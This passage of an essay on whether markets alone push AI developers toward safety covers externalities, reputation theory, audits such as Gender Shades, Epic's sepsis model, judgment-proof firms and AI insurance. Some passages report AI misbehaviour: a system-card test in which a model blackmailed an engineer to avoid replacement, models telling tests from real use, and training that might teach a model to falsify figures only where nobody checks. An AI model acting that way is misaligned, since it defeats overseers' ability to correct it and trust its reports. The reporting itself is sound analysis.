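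If the allegations are right, the customers gain from the harm. In the model, t is then negative, because a landlord will pay more for software that raises rents further, and a seller who makes the product fairer to tenants will lose sales to one who does not. Better-informed customers would make the problem worse. Tenants can refuse to rent from a particular landlord, but that gives them little power if most large landlords nearby use the same program. The pressure for change came from competition law. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to limit its use of competitors' recent private data. Competition law is much older than AI, so the case fits the broad sense of the claim but not the strict one.

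Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches fall between these two cases. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such matches.

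The customer here, a police department, has some reason to want accurate software, because arresting the wrong person wastes officers' time and leaves the thief free. But the suspect bears most of the harm and has no part in the purchase. A department may even prefer a program that always offers a name to one that often reports no match, if it cares more about getting leads than avoiding mistakes. Williams's lawsuit shifted part of his loss to the customer and led it to take more care. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition match.

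Microsoft, a large seller of facial recognition, has acknowledged the problem. Askell and colleagues report that it called for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. They explain that without liability or regulation, even a company that wants to prevent misuse may not find safeguards worth the cost. Microsoft's request fits the model well, though a company may have other motives for requesting rules, such as burdening smaller rivals.

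All three products are narrow, but market pressure works differently on each. Knowing whether a product is narrow or general-purpose doesn't help much in predicting who will be harmed when it fails. When a general-purpose chatbot gives a subscriber bad tax advice, for example, the subscriber pays the penalty and can cancel, much as with any other product.

### Misuse of general-purpose models

General-purpose models differ from narrow products most clearly in how easily they can be misused. A criminal has little use for a program that reads X-rays, but a model that writes fluent messages and working code can help someone defraud pensioners or break into a hospital's computers. That person may be a paying customer who gains from the harm, as RealPage's landlords allegedly did, and the victim may never learn which model was involved.

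Criminals are presumably a small minority of customers, so a laboratory gives up little revenue by banning them. The larger cost comes from honest users, because a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about poisons or a security engineer's request to test a company's own network. The safeguard inconveniences these customers but mostly protects strangers. In the model, x therefore includes lost sales as well as the cost of building the safeguard, and t is close to zero.

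Markets put some pressure on AI suppliers to prevent misuse, but it is weak. Businesses may avoid a supplier whose name keeps appearing in reports of fraud, and the supplier's own staff may object to working there. A hospital that buys a model may also worry that attackers will use the same model against it. But cancelling its subscription would not stop them, so this worry gives the hospital little reason to pay more for a model with better safeguards.

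People can also misuse some narrow products, such as the protein-design models discussed earlier and facial recognition, which can help a government track its critics.

### Would a developer's own danger be enough?

Defenders of the market have a serious reply for the largest risks, which is that a catastrophe that kills everyone would also kill the heads of the laboratory that caused it. Unlike a polluter who lives upwind of the factory, they could not escape the harm, so they already have a reason to be careful. If they are rational and well informed, the argument continues, they have no reason to race towards such a disaster.

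The care model can test this if the developer's own losses replace the customers'. Suppose the leaders of a laboratory and their families number 1,000, and they count only their own lives, valuing each at $10 million, close to the figure US regulators use. They have $10 billion at stake, which is a strong reason to take care. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and that each further $1 billion of safety work cuts it by 63 per cent. The leaders would spend about $700 million, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent. If all eight billion lives were counted at the same value, society would want them to spend nearly $17 billion, which would cut the risk to about one in 80 million.

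These figures are invented, and nobody knows how fast spending would reduce such a risk. The reply is right that fear for one's own life is a real incentive, but the example shows that leaders moved only by that fear would stop spending while the danger to everyone else was still enormous. If they also valued a stranger's life at just a thousandth of their own, they would keep spending until the risk was about one in 80,000. Leaders may well have that concern for others, but it comes from conscience, not from the market.

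The calculation also leaves out the reward for going ahead. Leaders who expect great wealth or fame from success may accept a risk to themselves that people who share the danger but not the reward would refuse. If they believe a rival will build the system anyway, they may also think that stopping would make them little safer.

The reply is much weaker for disasters short of extinction. An attack could shut down a country's hospitals without touching the laboratory whose model made it possible. The laboratory might face ruinous claims, but it could pay only up to the value of its assets. The attack would also damage the reputation of the whole industry, not just the laboratory's. Trout compares such an event to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and treats the reputational damage to the industry as a collective action problem, because each firm bears only part of the damage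 its own carelessness could do to all of them.

The reply also assumes that developers know how dangerous their systems are. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, and a founder who wrongly thinks a system is safe won't become more cautious because it could harm them too. Some people think the main problem with AI is ignorance rather than harm to outsiders. In their view, developers may act unwisely because nobody can predict what wide use of these systems will do over decades. A tax or a liability rule can make a firm take account of harm to strangers that it foresees. Where nobody foresees the harm, research and testing have to come first, because even a firm that must pay for every injury can't guard against one it hasn't imagined.

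## Find out whether buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one

The care model assumed that customers know their expected loss from a product. They often don't, and the seller then earns no return on testing, as with the $100 program.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out the consequences using second-hand cars; "lemons" is American slang for bad ones. The owner knows how good a car is and the buyer doesn't. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore sell. But if the price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $600, the better cars leave the market, the average value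 to owners falls to $300, and a buyer would pay only $450. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

The car market would not collapse completely if cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners. More generally, when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, most of the reward for making a better one goes to the whole group of sellers. A developer that tests its software thoroughly raises the average slightly and bears the full cost of the testing.

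Sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they sell, but AI developers may misjudge their own systems. He noted that trade goes on normally if both sides have the same estimate of quality, even a rough one. The market for an AI system can therefore survive when the developer and buyers are equally unsure of its quality. But the developer gets no reward for taking care if neither side can measure the results.

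Akerlof also listed institutions that help buyers who can't judge quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, although it is worth no more than the seller's ability to pay. Licences and diplomas certify skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding that brand next time. Brand names come closest to market pressure in the strict sense, and other economists have worked out when the threat of losing customers is strong enough to keep quality up.

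### What a reputation has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that buyers tell each other immediately and at no cost when a firm has cheated them. Even when word spreads this easily, a firm will cheat if its price only just covers the cost of an honest product, because it makes no profit on honest sales and so loses nothing when they stop. A firm keeps its promises only if it earns enough above cost that its future profits are worth more than the quick gain from cheating.

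The condition is easy to derive, including for buyers who notice cheating only some of the time. Let cH be the cost of making a unit carefully and cL the cost of a careless unit that looks the same on the day of sale. The price is p, the interest rate per period is r, and d is the chance that buyers notice cheating in the period when it happens. A firm that skimps for one period saves cH − cL on each unit. With probability d it is found out and loses all its future sales, which would have earned p − cH per unit in every later period. At interest rate r, that stream of profit is worth (p − cH)/r today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

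d·(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL

Rearranged, this gives the margin the firm must earn:

p − cH ≥ (r/d)(cH − cL)

A firm that plans to skimp in every period until somebody notices faces exactly the same condition.

Suppose a careful unit costs 80 to make, a careless one costs 60, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If buyers always notice cheating, a margin of 2 is enough to deter it, and the careful product can sell for 82. If they notice 5 per cent of the time, the margin must be 40 and the price 120. Buyers would then pay 60 more than for an openly careless version sold at cost, although the extra care costs only 20 to provide. If the added safety is worth 45 to them, they will refuse, and the careful version will disappear even though that safety is worth more than twice what it costs. For a fault that buyers notice one time in a thousand, the margin would have to be 2,000.

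In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Shapiro (1980) reached an equivalent formula for products with a continuous range of qualities. He gave safety features as an example of what buyers find hard to detect even after purchase. He also showed that a delay in detecting cheating has a similar effect. If cheating is always discovered, but only after ten years, the margin in the example must be about 32, because the firm can keep the saving in each of those years.

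In this theory, rivals can't compete such margins away by cutting prices, because customers who understand a firm's incentives will distrust an offer that seems too cheap. Klein and Leffler argued that firms instead compete by spending on things that would lose their value if the firm lost its reputation, such as brand advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit and shows customers that the firm has something to lose.

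Shapiro's model also bears on the broad sense of "alone", because a legal minimum standard limits how much a seller can save by cheating. If the law ruled out the worst shortcuts, so that skimping saved 10 instead of 20, the margin needed at a 5 per cent detection rate would fall from 40 to 20. Rules and reputation can therefore support each other, although a minimum standard also removes the cheapest product for people who would knowingly have chosen it.

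Someone judging a real system will rarely know its costs or margins but can often roughly estimate d. Two narrow products show how low d can be and what raises it.

### A hospital alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of US hospitals, released a model that uses those records to give each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. This should be an easy case for market incentives, because hospitals are among the most expert buyers, the product has only one task, and doctors eventually learn whether a patient had sepsis.

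In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 admissions to the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure, and a perfect model scores 100. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63.

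At the alert level tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all admissions. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alarm is supposed to help.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told IHPI that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising cases that doctors had already spotted. A hospital that read the product's information sheet would have seen a respectable number and had no easy way to learn that it didn't measure whether the model could detect sepsis before doctors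 did.

Price was little help either. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's year in review*, Epic said it did not charge for the sepsis model, so hospitals could not express doubt by paying less. The health news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, under a programme that also rewarded other technical upgrades and that Epic called voluntary. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, an Epic spokesperson defended the model by citing customers' results, including a 22 per cent fall in sepsis deaths at one health system, Prisma Health. That fall might have other causes, since a hospital that installs a sepsis alarm is probably trying to improve its sepsis care in other ways too.

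The results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version produced scores from 47 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 83 per cent. A recommendation from a hospital satisfied with the system was therefore weak evidence that it would work well at another.

Epic eventually responded in 2022 with a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients and which uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four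 health systems and found scores of 82 to 92 per cent, against 65 to 84 for the original on the same patients. But false alarms remain common. When the alert level was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

But the market responded slowly. The first outside test of the new version at several health systems, by Wong and colleagues, appeared more than three years after the release. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one, according to Epic's own count, which Wong and colleagues report.

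Hospitals do not necessarily choose the most accurate product either. Wong and colleagues note that several competing models have reported better results than Epic's second version, but a hospital can switch on Epic's model inside software it already has. In a 2024 survey, 80 per cent of US hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from the supplier of their records system. STAT drew the same conclusion in the headline of its article *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

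### Publishing the names of face analysis firms

The second case suggests that buyers can be informed fairly cheaply. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and used them to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, which makes Face++.

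Overall, the three products were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time, which a buyer might have found acceptable. But they misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A company that tried the software on its own mostly white and male managers would have thought it nearly perfect.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They included the three firms named in the original study and two others, Amazon and Kairos, that it had not examined. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

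| Firm | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named firms released new versions within seven months of the first audit. They improved so much in so short a time that the errors had evidently been fixable before the audit, but ordinary sales had not given the firms enough reason to fix them. In the formula, a public comparison raised d without a new law.

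The comparison is limited because the named firms were not chosen at random, and without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos we cannot tell how much those two had improved on their own. The named firms knew which kind of photograph the auditors would use, so some of their improvement may reflect preparation for this particular test. They may also have responded more to fear of bad publicity or regulation than to any loss of customers. Still, the gap between Microsoft's 1.5 per cent and Amazon's 31.4 per cent is hard to explain without the audit.

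An audit like this needs a product that outsiders can test and a task with right answers. Guessing gender from a photograph works well, and so does predicting sepsis if people can agree on what counts as a case.

### Why one test can't cover a general-purpose model

A buyer of a general-purpose model faces the same difficulties on a larger scale. Neural networks' decisions are hard to explain, as Askell and colleagues note, so the buyer has to judge the model by how it behaves on a sample of tasks.

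Narrow products take fewer trials to test for safety. A tester who runs n independent trials and sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible for software that reads X-rays, because a hospital has tens of thousands of old X-rays with known diagnoses. If a general-purpose model has a thousand different uses, and success at one is weak evidence about the others, the same assurance for every use would take about 30 million trials. Many of those uses, such as advice on a family quarrel, have no agreed right answer to score against.

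Success at one task is weak evidence about another. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard problems in mathematics and science but fail at apparently simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. People reasonably assume that an accountant who can handle a multinational's tax return can also add up a restaurant bill. A buyer who assumes the same of a model may skip simple tests that it would fail.

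Random sampling is also a poor way to measure the risk of misuse, because a fraudster looks for the rare wording that gets past a model's safeguards and will share it when it works. A model that refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests may offer little protection against someone who can try 10,000 variations.

Developers have trouble testing for dangerous abilities too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

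### What the laboratories disclose

The nearest thing a general-purpose model has to an information sheet is its system card, which the developer publishes with the model. A typical card from a frontier laboratory gives scores on standard tests, describes attempts to make the model produce harmful material, and reports how much the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. Some laboratories' cards also describe misbehaviour that testers deliberately provoked. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), for example, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model attempted to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

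This is far more candid than most product literature, but a buyer can't easily use it. The testers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the 84 per cent figure doesn't show how often a customer would encounter anything similar. A buyer also can't use it to compare the model with a rival's if the rival ran a different test or none. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results. A laboratory that looks harder for problems will find more of them, so its model may seem more dangerous than one from a company that barely looked. If buyers punish this candour, developers have an incentive to disclose less.

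The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reports an average of about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index, which added harder questions and several companies with low scores, but the range alone shows that customers have not forced the industry to meet a common standard of openness.

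Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens after release, including how people use the models and with what effects. The last gap matters most to a buyer trying to estimate a failure rate. The large frontier developers scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. This fits the face analysis case, where publicity led the worst performers to improve.

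A high transparency score does not prove that a model is safe, because a company could publish everything about a dangerous one. But transparency makes it more likely that someone outside the company will notice the danger. Other groups grade the laboratories' safety practices separately.

### Whether business buyers can find out for themselves

Many customers for general-purpose models are companies, and defenders of the market can reply that these buyers need neither system cards nor an index. A firm that wants a model to answer customers' questions can run it on 5,000 past conversations, compare its answers with those of its own staff, and do the same with a rival's model that afternoon. It only has to test the model for the use it has in mind. After purchase, it will have thousands of new examples every week to judge it by. If the model performs badly, the firm can switch suppliers, which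 is easier when several offer similar services than it was for hospitals tied to one records system.

The Michigan researchers worked at one of Epic's customers, so their sepsis study was a buyer's evaluation, and a very good one. In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79 per cent said they monitored or evaluated some of them after installation. The survey didn't measure how good these checks were. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) still describes limited evaluation on local data as a notable gap in hospitals' practice.

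Careful buyers can protect careless ones too. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a paper that extends Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm may keep its quality up to retain the customers who can recognise it. The number of careful buyers needed depends on the margin. With the earlier figures, an honest firm earns 40 on every unit. A cheat earns 60 but loses the careful buyers, so cheating stops paying once they make up a third of the market. This protection works only if everybody gets the same product, and it covers only the faults that careful buyers look for. For example, a bank that tests a chatbot on questions about mortgages has no reason to check whether the model would help somebody culture a virus.

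Daily use has a similar bias, because it reveals common faults much faster than rare ones. A company that uses a model 1,000 times a day has a 63 per cent chance of meeting a one-in-a-thousand failure on the first day, and will almost certainly meet one within a week. Its chance of meeting a one-in-10-million failure in a whole year is under 4 per cent. If the model handles a billion requests a day across all its customers, that rarer failure happens about 100 times a day, but hardly any customer has seen it. Only the supplier can add up the cases, and it may not recognise them.

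Customers also notice some kinds of error sooner than others. The sepsis model's false alarms were obvious to everyone on the ward, and STAT reports that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned the alerts off. Its missed cases were much harder to see because no alert drew attention to them. It took a study of tens of thousands of admissions to establish that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Any screening software has this problem. An employer soon notices if a program recommends hopeless candidates for interview, but never meets the good candidates it rejected.

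Daily use is therefore a good way to find faults that are frequent, show up quickly, can be traced to the product and bother the person using it. Examples include crashes in programs written by a coding assistant and some of the defects behind recalls of AI medical devices. It is a poor way to find rare disasters, slow effects such as staff losing a skill they no longer practise, and faults that users enjoy, such as a chatbot's flattery. It reveals almost nothing about what the model would do for a customer with worse intentions. This division only roughly matches the one between narrow and general-purpose systems, since the sepsis alarm had faults of both kinds. But a general-purpose model has many more uses that any one customer will never see.

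Complaints can also make a danger harder to detect. If customers report that a model used for bookkeeping has been falsifying figures, the developer's cheapest response is to train it until the reports stop. The training may remove the tendency, or it may teach the model to falsify figures only where nobody is likely to check, and customers would see the same improvement either way. Some AI safety researchers expect the second outcome to become common as models grow more capable.

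## Find out whether the seller could pay for the harm

Customers have little reason to make a firm pay for harm to strangers, but courts can make it pay. Because this relies on the law, the seller's ability to pay matters only under the broad sense of "alone". But even a perfect court can't collect money a firm doesn't have. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause, and such a firm has less reason to be careful than the law intends.

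### The most a firm can lose

Suppose the courts make a firm pay for every dollar of harm H, up to the value of its assets W. In the care model, the firm then does best by choosing the spending x that minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two. If the harm exceeds the firm's assets, and risk falls along the exponential curve used earlier, the firm stops when the probability of an accident reaches s/W. The best level for society is s/H, so the firm leaves H/W times too much risk.

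Dean Ball, who called himself a regulation sceptic in an interview with 80,000 Hours, has an example that Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. A criminal uses one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Suppose that the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the firm spends nothing on preventing it, and that each further $1 billion of care cuts the remaining chance by 63 per cent. These two figures and the shape of the curve are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The results are:

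| Most the firm can lose | Spending on care | Remaining probability | Multiple of the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion (all the harm) | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | 1 |
| $800 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.125% | 6.25 |
| $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.25% | 12.5 |
| $100 billion or less | nothing | 1% | 50 |

The firm worth $800 billion saves $1.8 billion by stopping early and adds about $5.3 billion to the expected harm.

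Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so is costly now. Baker thinks this is too strong, because the prospect of losing a whole company is a real incentive, though smaller than it should be. He also thinks $800 billion is too high for W, because much of a company's market value is goodwill, which would disappear in a crisis. He suggests the firm would be bankrupt once claims reached about $400 billion. The example also assumes that a court would blame the developer for a criminal's attack. If there were only a 50% chance of that, the firm's expected loss would halve again.

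Many disasters are small enough for a large laboratory to pay for. An article in Lawfare gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. A company worth $800 billion might survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but no company could pay for the pandemic.

A limit on losses also weakens the incentive to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a laboratory could build a system that shuts down misused accounts quickly, reducing the damage in Ball's example from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. The shareholders would lose everything either way, so the system is worth nothing to them.

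Sellers of narrow products can also be judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells software that controls gas boilers, and a fault causes $40 million of fires and poisonings. The harm is 20 times the firm's assets, a worse ratio than in Ball's example. A frontier laboratory could easily pay for the same harm. The judge therefore has to compare the worst plausible harm with the seller's assets. General-purpose models differ from narrow products mainly in how bad that harm could be.

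### A test on Texas oil wells

The best evidence that limited assets make firms careless comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that required producers to post a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer can't. Before the law, a small producer could run its wells until the oil was gone and then declare bankruptcy, leaving the state with unsealed "orphan" wells. The smallest fifth of producers each took in less than $27,000 a year, and sealing a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

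Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore look for sudden changes as the rule took effect, and compare small producers with large ones, which could mostly pay for damage anyway. Most of the detailed results are in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

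The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 per cent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent left, compared with 17 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate hardly changed. Firms that left after the rule took effect abandoned 65 per cent fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated, or 76 per cent fewer among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

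Other harms also fell. Violations of water protection rules dropped by about 23 per cent, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Using neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule, as a comparison, Boomhower found a 51 per cent fall in blowouts. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that water violations declined noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

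The theory predicts the difference between small and large firms, which makes other explanations less likely. The blowout result is weaker evidence because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms. Part of the improvement came from the worst operators closing and larger firms taking over most of their production. Some of the small firms that closed may have been careful, since the cost of assessing a tiny firm can push the price of a bond well above the losses an insurer expects.

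The study shows that the judgment-proof effect is large enough to measure in a real industry. But Texas producers faced familiar hazards with fairly predictable costs, so the study can't show how a laboratory would respond to the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

Firms can also become judgment-proof by changing who owns their assets. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a later study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after changing hands, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than those that stayed with the same owner. Wells that passed to small firms were especially likely to stay unsealed. Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. But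 a rich firm can also avoid paying to seal a well by selling it to a poor one, and an AI laboratory could do something similar by moving a risky project into a thinly funded subsidiary.

### What insurance adds

An insurer can make a distant, unlikely loss matter to a firm today. Suppose, in Ball's example, that an insurer could cover the whole $5 trillion loss and charged a premium equal to the expected loss. A laboratory that spent $2.1 billion on care would pay a premium of $6.25 billion. If it spent another $1.8 billion on care, the premium would fall to $1 billion. The laboratory would save far more than it spent, and would choose the level of care that is best for society.

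The laboratory would not buy full insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, it would spend $3.1 billion on care and its own expected losses. With full insurance and the best level of care, the total would be $4.9 billion, because the laboratory would be paying to protect victims whom it could otherwise leave uncompensated. This is why Trout argues that only a legal requirement will make judgment-proof firms insure.

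The insurer must also be able to see how careful each laboratory is. If it charged every laboratory the same premium, an insured laboratory would gain nothing from being careful, so it would spend nothing on care. The chance of the attack would rise to 1 per cent, eight times the level without insurance. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting a firm, making it pay the first part of any loss, adjusting its premium as its record changes, or refusing cover until it adopts certain precautions. They sometimes pay for safety research too. US car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout's test is whether these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

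### What AI insurers will cover

Insurers already sell some cover for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offers a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit.

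This kind of insurance best suits narrow products. A firm that sells software for detecting card fraud can state the task, supply a year of past payments and let the insurer measure the error rate. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some policies cover only a model that the customer has declared, and only when it is used for its declared purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. But other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out even a neural network that does only one job.

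Many ordinary liability policies, by contrast, are moving towards excluding AI. Businesses carry general liability insurance against claims for injuries, damaged property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation in an advertisement. Insurers used to write these policies without mentioning AI, so the policies often covered it by default. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest (CG 40 47) removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover a firm's products and completed work.

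Insurers took up the idea quickly. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law. The count doesn't show how many customers have the clause in their policies. But Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product (one from a fully state-licensed insurer) was available to replace the lost cover.

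The exclusions don't neatly separate narrow systems from general-purpose ones. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code, so a narrow program that only draws company logos counts as generative. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI, which would remove cover for a program that reads X-rays as well as for a chatbot. Munich Re sells some cover for generative AI, so generality doesn't make a system uninsurable.

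The law firm Fenwick's guide, *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, attributes the insurers' retreat to the systems' opacity, the difficulty of modeling their losses, and the possibility that a failure could cause very widespread harm. Fenwick also notes that insurers treated computer attacks much the same way. They left them unmentioned in ordinary policies, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate cyber insurance. AI insurance may follow the same path. Cyber policies are still the most dependable cover for AI-related attacks and data breaches, but they were not written to cover harmful advice from a model.

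New specialist insurers have begun to fill part of the gap. Testudo, which works through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for companies that use generative AI supplied by others. It covers injuries, property damage, financial losses, copyright claims and leaks of private data. Independent Agent reported before the launch that Testudo would not yet insure AI developers or firms that customise general-purpose models, and that it would not require "invasive, time-consuming audits". Customers will appreciate the lighter scrutiny, but it gives Testudo less chance to make them safer.

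Losing insurance doesn't necessarily make a firm more reckless. A rich company that must pay its own claims has a strong reason to supervise a chatbot closely. A poor company that loses its insurance has little more to lose than before, and its victims are less likely to be compensated.

The largest AI developers can't get nearly as much insurance as they want. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Hindustan Times that they would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits if people think it is scarce, but the published limits support his claim. Munich Re's $50 million limit is one hundred-thousandth of the harm in Ball's example.

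Some developers have therefore considered insuring themselves by setting aside their own money for claims. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money to pay a $1.5 billion settlement. Setting money aside helps a firm pay ordinary claims promptly, but it does not increase W, because the money already belonged to the firm.

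### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without accidents cover the losses of the few who have them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will pay more than $130 million in fewer than one year in 500.

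Suppose that all 10,000 firms build on the same model, and that the only danger is a fault that strikes them all at once. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer's average annual cost is still $100 million. But the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If it holds $130 million, it can pay each customer only about 1.3 cents on the dollar, which makes the insurer itself judgment-proof.

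Real losses would fall between these extremes, because customers use a shared model in different ways. One hospital might catch an error that another would act on. But an insurer might not be able to offset its losses by selling other kinds of insurance, since AI is expected to affect almost every type of risk insured today, according to Tufts Now.

General-purpose models make correlated losses more likely because many unrelated businesses can depend on the same model. A narrow product with a large market share poses a similar risk. For example, hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, so a faulty update could have reached many of them at once.

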